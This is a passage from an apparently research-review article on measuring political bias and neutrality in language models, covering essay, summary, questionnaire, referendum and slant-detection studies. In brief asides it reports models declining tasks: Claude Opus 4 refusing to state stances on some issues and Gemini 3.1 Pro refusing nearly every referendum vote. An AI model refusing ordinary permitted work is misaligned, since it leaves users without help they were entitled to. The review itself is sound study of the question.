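| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 48 |

"For" means agreement with the proposition as worded, and the propositions span the political spectrum. They include both "Lower taxes" and "The rich should pay more tax". One proposition would introduce a third legal gender, and another would repeal the Gender Recognition Act, a repeal that the two most conservative parties want. On a scale where +2 is full support, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on the third legal gender and +0.79 on the repeal. It is hard to think of a political outlook that would produce both scores, but a tendency to argue for whatever proposition is given easily would.

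The prompts may have encouraged one-sided essays. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of the neutral framing is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a student given that assignment would write in favour. On this reading, Grok and DeepSeek followed an implied request when they took a side on 50 and 38 issues, and GPT did not when it stayed neutral on 77. GPT could write for a side when the prompt was explicit, and did so 83% of the time when told that the idea was good. Whether its default is better depends on the user. It would help someone trying to understand the euro debate more than Grok's would, but someone who wanted the case for the euro would get a survey of the debate instead.

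Comparing the models with each other removes most of this problem, since they all received the same wording. Grok stands out as more conservative on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03. On the third legal gender it scored −0.46, but of its 77 texts on that issue, 12 were for it, 25 were neutral, 37 were against it and 3 were refusals. The side a user got therefore depended heavily on the type of text they asked for, such as a speech or a report.

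Bruinsma and colleagues also measured how far each model's average positions were from those of the parties. The Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Parties can only score −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that scored 0 on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and nearest to the one with the mildest answers. This alone may determine which party is nearest to a model as neutral as GPT.

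### The Washington Post's thirty-word answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post put 30 political questions to six models and sorted each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, still gave only left-leaning arguments in 50% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers.

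The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, repeats the test on two of the models. It first gets results close to the newspaper's, then removes the restrictions one at a time. The last step also drops "fringe" questions, where fewer than 30% of a party's voters hold the view assigned to their side. One of these was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, with "yes" assigned to Republicans.

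| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Thirty words leave room for about one argument, so the original test mostly measures which argument a model puts first. That is useful to know because people do ask for short answers, but it is weak evidence about answers of ordinary length. The instructions also told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the word "essay" may have made them argue like essayists, though the effect was within the margin of error.

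However, the replication still found that GPT-5.5 leaned left. The author had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers again by a stricter standard, checking whether a reply that included both sides still favoured one. In the final condition, 81% of GPT-5.5's answers contained arguments from both sides, yet 73% of its answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29% of Claude Opus 4.8's. The judges placed 67% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre overall, but only 11% solidly on the left. The Post's method would give full marks to a reply that sets out both cases and then subtly favours one, which is probably the most common kind of slant in long answers.

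### Summaries of the news

A request for a summary gives the model less freedom than a request for an essay, because the content already exists. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, studied four models of that time (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Google's PaLM 2) with 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Each model wrote three summaries of every article: a default one, a pro-Democratic one and a pro-Republican one. The researchers then trained one program to tell default summaries from Democratic ones, and another to tell default summaries from Republican ones. The more alike two sets of texts are, the more mistakes such a program makes, so they defined:

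polarization index = accuracy on Democratic against default − accuracy on Republican against default

If the two programs are right 55% and 58% of the time, for example, the index is −3 points, which means the default summaries are closer to the Democratic ones. The actual average was −2.83 points. The lowest value, −9.49 for PaLM 2, and the highest, +1.33 for Vicuna, were both on guns.

This lean is small, and the index is flawed because it doesn't compare each summary with its article. If the articles leaned left, faithful summaries would too. The index would also be negative if a model exaggerated more when imitating a Republican than when imitating a Democrat.

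*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compares the slant of news articles with the slant of their AI summaries. It covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles, produced by the tools built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. Summaries of neutral articles were neutral 94.7% of the time. Summaries were less slanted than their source for 28% of the left-leaning articles and 33% of the right-leaning ones. Most summaries of slanted articles therefore kept the slant, as an accurate summary arguably should.

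The tools treated the two parties less evenly. They toned down 41% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them, compared with 35% and 33% for Democrats. Republicans therefore lose more praise than criticism, the same direction as the 2024 finding. Xia and colleagues think this may only reflect differences in how the articles express praise and hostility.

Two other studies seem to contradict each other. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models for faithful summaries, about 100 tokens (word fragments) long, of articles from a collection with equal numbers from the left, centre and right. A model judge gave the summary the same label as the article only 38% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of the errors were towards the centre. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) covers summaries that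 combine several articles, again with equal numbers from each side, but there centrist content made up only 4% to 22% of the output. Most of the models gave too much room to the right, whose share reached 66% for the largest Gemma 3 model.

The tasks differ enough to explain much of this. Summarizing one article in a few lines removes the adjectives and asides that carry its slant. A model summarizing several articles has to choose what to keep from them, and it may keep pointed claims more often than careful ones. The second study also used smaller open models, and the smaller Qwen 2.5 models among them leaned left instead.

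### The language of the prompt and the origin of the model

The ten models in IssueBench wrote very similar things about nearly every issue. They differed most on two issues, both about Chinese politics. Qwen and DeepSeek, the Chinese models, were often neutral about China's internet restrictions and mostly favourable about its political system, while the others were more negative about both.

Lim and Röttger (2026) followed this up in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* with 60 issues, half from American news about China and half from Chinese news about the United States. They put the issues into 100 IssueBench templates, in English and Chinese, and tested two American and two Chinese models. Between 43% and 67% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model, language and topic. The table shows the answers on the issues about China.

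| Model | For / against, English | For / against, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% / 33% | 31% / 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 12% / 40% | 22% / 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% / 34% | 38% / 15% |
| Qwen 3 | 13% / 27% | 39% / 11% |

Every model, including the American ones, wrote friendlier texts in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini can answer the same question with texts that lean in opposite directions depending on whether it is asked in Chinese or English. On issues about the United States, the share of answers against rose from about 19% in English to about 30% in Chinese for the two Chinese models, but barely changed for the American models. These figures need some care because the issues include some, such as closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, where a favourable text is not pro-American.

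To compare the two influences, Lim and Röttger measured the distance between the distributions of labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Changing the language shifted the distribution by 0.066 on average, and changing the model's country of origin shifted it by 0.056. The difference is statistically significant, but it is small and based on only two models per country, so it deserves little weight. Language mattered more for the issues about China, and country of origin mattered more for most of the issues about the United States.

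The effect extends beyond these two countries. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, seven of which involve countries with different languages, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On those seven, the models' stances reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. On all four issues that concerned the Chinese government, DeepSeek held to that government's position no matter how the researchers asked.

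### Why the results disagree

OpenAI's models were the most neutral of the six in the Swedish test and the most one-sided of the six in the Washington Post's test, a few months apart. Grok's ranking changed almost as much: Grok-3-mini was neutral on 78 issues in IssueBench, more than any other model there, while Grok 4.3 was neutral on fewer issues than any other model in the Swedish test. These are different versions, and developers change how their models handle politics, so some of the shift may reflect real changes. But the Post's length limit alone accounts for 18 points of GPT-5.5's 80% in its test, and the rest of its instructions account for another 28, an effect large enough that it could easily reverse a ranking.

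How often a model writes neutral text depends as much on the issues as on the model. Two of the studies tested GPT-4o-mini with templates from the same source. In IssueBench, most of its texts were neutral on a third of the issues. With Lim and Röttger's English prompts, 54% to 67% of its answers were neutral. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a share of issues, the second is a share of answers, and the studies used different judges. Still, most of Lim and Röttger's phrases, such as "U.S. policy on Taiwan", name a topic but no goal. Many IssueBench phrases name a goal, and the Swedish propositions state a demand. The more a prompt sounds like a demand, the more a cooperative model will argue for it. Most of GPT 5.4 mini's lean disappeared when Chalkidis replaced templates with more natural prompts, which suggests the same thing.

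Findings are more consistent on the direction of the lean than on its size. Where the sides are those of American politics, IssueBench, the Post's test, its replication and the 2024 summaries all find a lean to the left, even though their tasks and scoring methods are quite different. Human readers' ratings in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* show the same lean for every model but Grok. The lean also varies by issue in those ratings, and on a few issues most of the models' default answers fell on the conservative side.

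## Taking a middle position on request

A model's default answers don't show whether it could take a middle position if the task called for one. Researchers have tested this by adding a neutral option to a question, telling a model to answer as a centrist, or asking it for text at a given point on a political scale.

In all these tests, an answer can be moderate in its content or only in its wording. "Raise the minimum wage by a third over six years, and exempt firms with fewer than ten employees" contains no hedges, but it is a middle position because each side gets part of what it wants. "A much higher minimum wage would arguably be beneficial in many cases" has several hedges but still supports one side. A model that had learned only moderate wording would respond to a request for moderation by softening its language without changing its position.

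### Neutral as one of the options

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions that people disagree on, from political topics on the website ProCon.org to moral dilemmas and matters of taste. They gave the questions to five models, all now old, in several roles. As an answerer, the model could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. As a judge, it read two texts of up to 100 words, one for each side, and picked the better one or declared a tie. In another version of this role, it scored each text separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral. In debates, two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds and a third copy named a winner or a tie. The table shows how often the result was neutral on 100 ProCon topics.

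| Model | Answering | Comparing two texts | Scoring texts separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | under 1% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | under 1% | 26% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% | 38% |

Radharapu and colleagues suggest that training models to give nuanced answers may create only a "facade of neutrality", but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The judges were prompted to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, so they could prefer one of two short texts without agreeing with its conclusion. An exact tie on a scale from 0 to 10 is also a strict standard, since the two scores typically differed by only about one point.

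The researchers also had other models supply the debates. Each judge's rate of ties barely changed, and they infer that a judge sticks to its own stance. The stable rate doesn't establish this, because a judge could declare the same number of ties and still pick different winners. It is safer to conclude that a judge that almost never declares a tie is poorly suited to questions that have no agreed answer.

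The high scores in the answering role are also less impressive than they look. In a pilot test that did not offer "debatable" as an option, GPT-4o often picked a side. And when the option was available, models used it much less on disputes that are not famous. One set of stories was used to test judgments about who or what caused an event. In one story, a man stops to help an injured stranger and is late to collect his son from school, so a neighbour drives the boy home and a drunk driver hits the car. At least 30% of the human annotators disagreed with the majority on every story in the set, but Claude and GPT-4o gave a neutral answer to only 22% of the stories. This is what one would expect if the models had learned which topics are known to be controversial and were not judging from a question's content whether people would disagree about it. However, taking a side on a story that divides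 people 65 to 35 isn't clearly a mistake.

A newer test seems to show the opposite of the first column. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) uses issues that divide people within the same political camp, where each option is normal practice somewhere. For example, Germany regulates sex work as a legal trade while Sweden punishes the buyers, and Germany has closed its nuclear power stations while France still runs its own. Models answered on a five-point scale between two policies, with the midpoint meaning indifference. Both small and large models rarely chose the midpoint, and when they took a side, they agreed closely with each other.

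The difference probably comes from what the middle option means. Someone who sees strong reasons for both nuclear policies has what Nighojkar and colleagues call conflicting neutrality, and would be wrong to report indifference. The scale also has no option for a compromise, such as running the existing reactors and building no more. A model that avoids the midpoint may therefore still understand moderate positions well. The result does show that models usually state a preference when the format asks for one.

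Nikolaev also found that the models were often incoherent, so some of their stated preferences may not reflect a stable stance. The answer format can cause some of this incoherence. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes the yes-no bias to the form of the question rather than a change in the model's moral judgment.

### When the middle option is a compromise

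More informative tests offer better middle options. *AIRiskDilemmas*, a set of moral dilemmas, normally forces a choice between two actions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal", for actions that are equally valid or invalid, and "Depends", for cases the model cannot decide. It reports how often models give these answers separately and excludes them when ranking a model's values. This avoids recording indecision as a weak preference, but neither answer identifies what a person facing the dilemma should do.

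In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), people and models chose among a dilemma's two original actions, a compromise, and an alternative that reframed the problem. The model was an adviser in some dilemmas and the agent in others. The table shows how often GPT-5 made the same type of choice as people.

| What people chose | GPT-5 also did so, adviser | GPT-5 also did so, agent |
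|---|---|---|
| The compromise or the reframed alternative | 80% | 66% |
| One of the two original actions | 50% | 35% |

Most of the agreement in the first row came from the compromise. The second row shows that GPT-5 often passed over the original actions in dilemmas where people picked one of them. If anything, it was too willing to compromise. These are moral dilemmas, not political disputes, and the model only had to recognise a compromise that was already on the list. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that models avoid the middle in general. They are much more willing to take a middle position when it is a course of action than when it means having no preference.

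Some models avoid choosing by declining to answer. *MillStone* (2025) explicitly asked nine models to take a stance on 107 issues. Claude Opus 4 refused in more than 30% of its responses on 19 of them, especially controversial political ones, while the other models rarely refused. On other issues, Claude Opus 4 was often strongly against a position, for example on whether hosting the Olympics benefits a city's economy. Counting its refusals as neutral could therefore give the false impression that it was the most moderate of the nine.

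*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) avoids this error by leaving refusals out of a system's average position. Its scoring rules also distinguish presenting two sides without judging between them from holding a moderate view. With refusals left out, a model that declines nine questions and takes a left-wing position on the tenth counts as a left-wing model that seldom answers. Giving each refusal a middle score would place the same model close to the centre.

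### Three ways to score near the centre

A related problem is that a respondent can score in the middle of a questionnaire with many items without giving a single moderate answer. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, studied this with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that dates from 2001. Respondents rate 62 propositions on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A formula turns the answers into an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and +10.

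A score near zero can come from mild answers, from strong answers that point in opposite directions and cancel out, or from a model that hardly responds to the propositions at all. Answering at random gives an expected score of zero on both axes. So does always picking the option in the same position, if the researchers reverse the order of the options half the time and average the results. Without this reversal, a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about +4.4 on the social axis and look authoritarian.

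To tell these cases apart, Debevc and colleagues looked at the individual answers of eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They tested 300 combinations of language, instructions and option order, and recorded each model's most probable answer to every proposition. They calculated the share of strong answers ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree") and the share that pointed in a given political direction. A model whose answers didn't depend on the content would score 50% on direction. The table shows economic answers for four of the models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. The last column is calculated from the published share of answers that pointed right.

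| Model | Strong answers: no role | Strong answers: centrist | Pointing left: no role | Pointing left: centrist | Pointing left: right-wing libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 79% | 76% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 19% | 61% | 59% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 21% | 71% | 64% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 41% | 67% | 64% | 24% |

The smallest model scored near the centre of the compass because it did not respond to the content of the questions. Nearly four fifths of its answers were strong, and they pointed left half the time whatever role it had. The score alone could be mistaken for a sign of balance.

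The larger models did respond to the content, but they treated "centrist" mainly as an instruction to answer less strongly. Gemma 3 27B changed most of its strong answers to mild ones, for example from "strongly agree" to "agree", but almost two thirds of its economic answers still pointed left. On the social axis, its strong answers fell from 57% to 26%, while the share of answers in the libertarian direction barely changed, from 70% to 71%.

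The same model gave right-wing answers to 85% of the economic propositions when told to be a right-wing libertarian, so an inability to change sides can't explain this result. The model had apparently learned what the other side thinks but did not use that information when asked to take a centrist position.

It is less clear how far the direction should have moved, because real centrists might not score 50% on this test. Its propositions include one about racial superiority and another about astrology, and a centrist would readily reject many such statements. The test's zero point is also not the average position of any population. A sample of self-described centrists would provide a fairer target, but the study has none. Choosing the milder answers is also a sensible part of playing a centrist, since none of the test's four options is neutral. The economic result is still hard to read as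 a full grasp of the role, because someone who accepts some left-wing and some right-wing economic policies would probably differ from a left-winger in more than how strongly they agree or disagree.

Another instruction in the same study suggests why mixed positions may be difficult. When told to be a left-wing authoritarian, Gemma 3 27B gave left-wing answers to 89% of the economic propositions but authoritarian answers to only 53% of the social ones, compared with 81% when told to be a right-wing authoritarian. Explaining one answer in the left-wing role, it argued against retribution and for reforming offenders and tackling the conditions that lead people to crime. The model seems to have taken "left" to include the social views that usually go with it. A centrist who takes some positions from each side also holds an unusual combination of views. However, Debevc and colleagues don't identify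 a cause, and they note that the way the test classifies answers may be partly responsible. All eight models are also small compared with the leading models of late 2026, which may handle such roles better.

### Swiss referendums

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares language models' answers to a political questionnaire with their votes on actual Swiss proposals. Barmettler first gave 66 models the questions from Smartvote, an online service that matches Swiss voters with candidates. The models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Leading models then voted Yes or No on 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, using the short summaries from the government's official booklets. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every vote, which left eight models for the comparison.

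On the questionnaire, these eight agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre, a party in the middle of the Swiss spectrum. On the referendums, they agreed with The Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats, so their position on the questionnaire did not predict how they voted.

A centrist voting pattern can arise for reasons that have little to do with moderation. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, voted as The Centre recommended on 88% of the ballots where the party took a position, but nobody had asked the models to be moderate. The pattern still looks like strong evidence of moderate content, because a Yes or No vote leaves no room for hedging and a voter can be centrist only through the pattern of choices.

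A habit of voting No can make a model appear to have moved towards the centre or the right. Grok 4.20 voted Yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler calls this aversion to change. The parties of the left more often recommend change, so a voter who rejects nearly everything will disagree with them most often. Mistral's tendency to vote No varied by language. It voted Yes on 17% of the proposals in German, but in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers, it refused to vote on 42% of the proposals and voted Yes on 82% of the rest.

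Another possible reason is that GPT-5.4 remembered the results. It voted Yes about half the time and matched the national result on 47 of the 48 referendums, and news reports of the results were probably in its training text. Barmettler accepts that this could explain the match with the public but argues that it can't explain the shift towards the centre parties, because knowing a result does not determine whose recommendation a model follows. That argument seems mistaken, because centre parties are on the winning side more often than parties at either end, so a model that just recalled the results would appear centrist.

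Referendums held after a model's release help test for memorisation, because the model can't have learned their results in training. Cohere's Command A matched the public on 80% of the earlier votes and 75% of the later ones, and Llama 4 Maverick on 75% and 62.5%. Each model was tested on only eight later votes, so the drops could reflect substantial memorisation or none.

Barmettler favours the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become more cautious once a specific bill states its costs. This is plausible, but the two tests also differ in other ways. Smartvote has four possible answers, while a referendum has two. Smartvote's questions are also fairly concrete, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against, whereas the main referendum test supplied only a summary.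 A cleaner experiment would present one policy both as a general aim and as a bill with a budget, with the same answer options each time.

### Writing to a point on a scale

Writing an answer requires more knowledge of moderate positions than choosing one. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, tested writing answers as part of a project on measuring ideology. They began the project to prove to a colleague that asking a model for political scores was a terrible idea, but they changed their minds. When they asked GPT-3.5 to place American senators on an ideological scale, its scores correlated highly with established ones based on votes in Congress and on campaign donations.

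They then reversed the task:

1. They gave a model a list of senators with their scores, to fix the meaning of the scale.
2. They chose an issue, such as climate and environment, and a score, such as +3, which is moderately conservative on a scale that runs from −10 to +10.
3. The model described the policies that a lawmaker with that score might support.
4. Another model read the description, with the same list of senators, and assigned a score to it.

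Across 18 issues, the researchers found "a surprising degree of internal consistency" between the score requested and the score assigned. The text one model wrote contained enough information for the other model to recover roughly the intended score.

This result doesn't show whether the scoring model responded to the policies in a text or to their wording. A text at +3 might propose different policies from one at +8, or the same policies in gentler terms, with phrases like "modest reforms" and "where appropriate". To separate content from wording, researchers could remove the hedges from the texts and score them again. If the mild texts then scored as far from the centre as the strong ones, their moderation was only in the wording. Both models may also be wrong in the same way about what a moderate conservative wants. Ratings from people who know the legislators would test whether the models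 placed the policies correctly.

Another part of the project supports a more favourable view. When asked to rate a tweet announcing a run for re-election, GPT-4 replied that the text contained no policy position and gave it no rating instead of a zero. In the larger tests, scores became more consistent when a model first decided whether a tweet was ideological. The models of 2023 could therefore distinguish moderate text from text with no political position, a distinction that many neutrality scores do not capture.

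*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) uses five ideological grades, each defined by policy. On energy, the "progressive left" would ban fossil fuels immediately, the "left wing" would move to renewable energy over a decade, and the "centre" would offer tax incentives that both parties can support. The other two grades cover mainstream conservatives and those who refuse any compromise. The three energy positions are all stated without hedging. The first two differ in speed, and the centrist one replaces a required transition with an incentive.

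To teach these grades, the researchers gathered 250,760 statements by 447 American politicians on 65 topics. They scored the politicians' ideology by which bills they sponsored together, since members of Congress with similar views tend to back the same bills. They then trained versions of three models (Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3) for the different grades, using tasks such as answering policy questions, completing passages from party manifestos and ranking statements by ideology. One test compared the models' simulated votes on bills in Congress with the votes of politicians of the same grade.

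Training substantially improved the models' ability to represent the five grades and tell them apart, while naming the ideology in the prompt added only a little. This suggests that models can learn moderate content from the records of people who hold moderate views, and that the word "centrist" in a prompt may not be enough to elicit it. However, these were base models, without the post-training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions, so their weak response to prompts provides little evidence of how a current assistant would respond.

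The training labels are also a weak guide to moderate positions, because a politician's score summarises a whole record of sponsored bills. Someone with a middle score may be firmly conservative on guns and firmly liberal on health care. If every statement gets its speaker's score, the "centre" material will contain some strong statements from each side. A model trained on it might be centrist on average but offer no compromise on either issue.

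## Recognising and repairing slanted text

A user can ask a model whether a finished text is neutral, or ask it to rewrite the text to remove the slant. Every model judge does the first task when it scores neutrality. The second is harder to score, since a rewrite can remove the slant but damage the text in other ways.

### Spotting slant in Wikipedia edits

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-3.5, Mistral-Medium and an early-2024 version of GPT-4 on both tasks, comparing the results with the decisions of Wikipedia's editors. The scores are now out of date, but tests of newer models have found some of the same errors.

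The test sentences came from a collection of sentence pairs. Each pair contains a sentence that an editor had changed for breaking Wikipedia's neutral point of view rule and the editor's corrected version. The researchers drew 300 sentences, half biased and half corrected, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each model labelled the sentences under six prompts. Some prompts gave no definition of neutrality and others quoted Wikipedia's policy, with or without ten labelled examples.

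Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Average accuracy was 58%, and GPT-4 did best with 63%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step and giving it 20 worked examples raised its accuracy only to 64%. The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called too many sentences biased (83%), Mistral-Medium called too many neutral, and GPT-4 made both mistakes about equally often. All the models were given the same sentences and prompts, so these tendencies came from the models.

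Ashkinaze and colleagues traced many of the results to single words. The models usually detected a biased sentence if it contained a strongly subjective word such as "brilliant", but they tended to miss biased sentences without one, such as a statement that a bill "protects americans against discrimination based on their genetic information". The editor presumably objected to presenting the bill's promise as its effect. Relying on such words also caused false alarms. GPT-4 labelled a neutral sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite as biased for stating an opinion as fact, even though the sentence correctly attributed the opinion to the advertisement.

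Some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable. Each label reflects one editor's judgment at one time, and the models received each sentence without the surrounding article. An editor's correction can also leave slant in place or add some. One editor changed the claim that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions to the stronger claim that it "treats" them. A model that labelled the corrected sentence biased would be marked wrong, even though there is a good argument for that label.

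*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) reports that models trained on Wikipedia editors' past decisions generally judge the tone of Wikipedia articles well. It advises against using them to compare Wikipedia with other sources, because they may pick up differences of style. The low scores in *Seeing Like an AI* therefore probably reflect unfamiliarity with Wikipedia editors' house style as well as difficulty with slant in general.

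### Tests of newer models

Models from 2025 still have trouble recognising neutral text, at least when judged against human labels. In *Read Between the Lines*, Lia, Dipta and colleagues (2025) gave 28 models 200 Bangla news articles about disputed events in Bangladesh. Human annotators had labelled 72 of the articles neutral, 95 critical of the government and 33 favourable to it. The models were best at recognising criticism. The table shows five models' results on the neutral articles, and its last column is calculated from the published rates.

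| Model | Neutral articles it found | Its "neutral" labels that were right | Articles it called neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 80% | about 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 61% | about 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 63% | about 79 |
| Grok 4 | 75% | 60% | about 90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 52% | about 104 |

Llama labelled half of the neutral articles as slanted, while GPT-5 mini labelled nearly 50% more articles as neutral than the annotators did. Gemini labelled the right number of articles as neutral, but often the wrong ones.

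The models' explanations show the same trouble with attribution as the Obama example. A large Qwen model labelled a neutral article pro-government because it quoted the government's attacks on an opposition party, and a small one labelled another article critical because it reported the opposition's accusations in detail. Polite forms of address also misled models, since Bangla reporters often add terms such as "Respected" to a minister's name by convention. Conversely, a model called an article neutral because it presented both the protesters' accusations and the other side's denials, although the annotators thought the framing favoured the critics.

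However, these articles are hard for people too. The first two annotators agreed on only 73.5% of them, and most of their disagreements involved the neutral label. A third annotator settled the disagreements after considering the outlets' political affiliations. The models judged the text of the article, and the best one matched the final labels 74% of the time. On this evidence, the better models are about as reliable as one trained reader, which isn't reliable enough to settle a close case.

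The results were worse on American news. In addition to the summary test described earlier, Kennedy and colleagues had their nine models label 12,000 articles as left, centre or right, with equal numbers of each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 48% of the time and GPT-5 47.5%, compared with 33% for guessing. The commercial models called too many articles centrist. Some of these errors are understandable, because the reference labels are coarse and an article labelled "left" may contain little visible slant.

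The same models scored highly at writing centrist text, but the scores probably overstate their skill. When Kennedy and colleagues asked for centrist summaries, Gemini 3 Pro, acting as judge, labelled between 89% and 97% of each model's summaries "center". Gemini 3 Pro is one of the commercial models that overuse that label.

Neutral text is hard to classify in other settings as well. *GENDIS* (2026) tested models on YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-5-nano scored 0.56 at sorting relevant comments into negative, positive and neutral, and a classifier trained on labelled comments scored 0.67. When the classifier also had to decide which comments were relevant, neutral was its weakest class.

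### Requiring evidence of slant

A stricter procedure can make recognition much better. Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026), in *MABPD*, used three copies of Llama 3.3 70B with different jobs. One looks for biased wording, one for loaded terms and unsupported claims, and one for slanted framing. Clear cases get a quick verdict. In doubtful cases each copy votes "biased", "neutral" or "uncertain", and the program weights its vote:

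weight = importance of the role × confidence × evidence factor

A vote of "biased" that quotes nothing from the text has an evidence factor of 0, while a vote of "neutral" without a quotation has a factor of 0.6. Suppose the copy that looks for biased wording, whose role counts 0.5, votes "biased" with 90% confidence but quotes nothing. Its vote has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0 = 0. If the framing copy, whose role counts 0.25, votes "neutral" with 80% confidence and also quotes nothing, its vote has a weight of 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.12 and outweighs the first. The program also checks that quotations appear in the text.

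The system correctly classified 83.5% of 1,000 sentences from an American news dataset that media experts had labelled as biased or neutral. It had no training on that dataset, yet it did about as well as the best models that had. This accuracy isn't directly comparable with the 64% on Wikipedia edits, because the sentences and labels differ. Removing the debate step while keeping the same underlying model lowered F1 by up to 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, which is better evidence that procedure matters. The evidence rule makes sense for words such as "brilliant", but it would help less with slant by omission, because there is no text to quote.

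Another common safeguard is to check whether a judge's ratings stay the same when the prompt changes. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, 86.25% of the judges' ratings on a five-point scale did not change when the researchers reworded the prompt. This suggests that the judges were consistent, but it is little evidence that they were accurate. GPT-4's accuracy on the Wikipedia edits was poor with every prompt and also barely changed between them.

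### Strong opinions labelled neutral

Mislabelling opinions as neutral matters most when researchers use a model to measure public opinion. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label 280 tweets about abortion as "against", "in favour" or "none". Human annotators had labelled 67.5% of them "against". With a plain prompt, Zephyr labelled only 27.9% "against", and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9% that way. The models labelled many of the other opposed tweets "none", an error that Kotte calls neutrality bias. Anyone who relied on Zephyr's labels would have missed that most of the tweets opposed abortion.

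Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Emphasising safety and fairness lowered Mistral's figure to 37.1% but raised Qwen's to 46.1%. Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised Mistral's figure to 53.9%, the closest any model came to the human figure, but lowered Qwen's to 40.7%.

Kotte suspects that training has taught models to prefer answers that sound acceptable, an effect called social desirability. That may be right, but it would also have to explain the opposite error. Mistral labelled 60.4% of harmless tweets as hate speech, and Qwen 53.3%, so these models did not avoid strong labels in general. A simpler possibility is that many tweets express opposition indirectly and small models miss it. Analysing individual tweets would help to separate the two explanations, but Kotte did not do this. The label "none" also combines true neutrality, conflicting neutrality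 and tweets about something else. The models have only about 7 billion parameters each, and all the evidence of neutrality bias comes from one topic, so the size of the effect may not be the same in leading models. But the effect is in the same direction as the excess of "center" labels that Kennedy and colleagues found in much stronger models.

In an older experiment, reported in *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 continue the openings of political news articles and then label the political leaning of what it had written. The model labelled about 70% of its continuations centrist. Using other methods, which matched the text with human-written articles, the researchers classed around 15% as centrist. They conclude that the model tends to judge its own text as objective.

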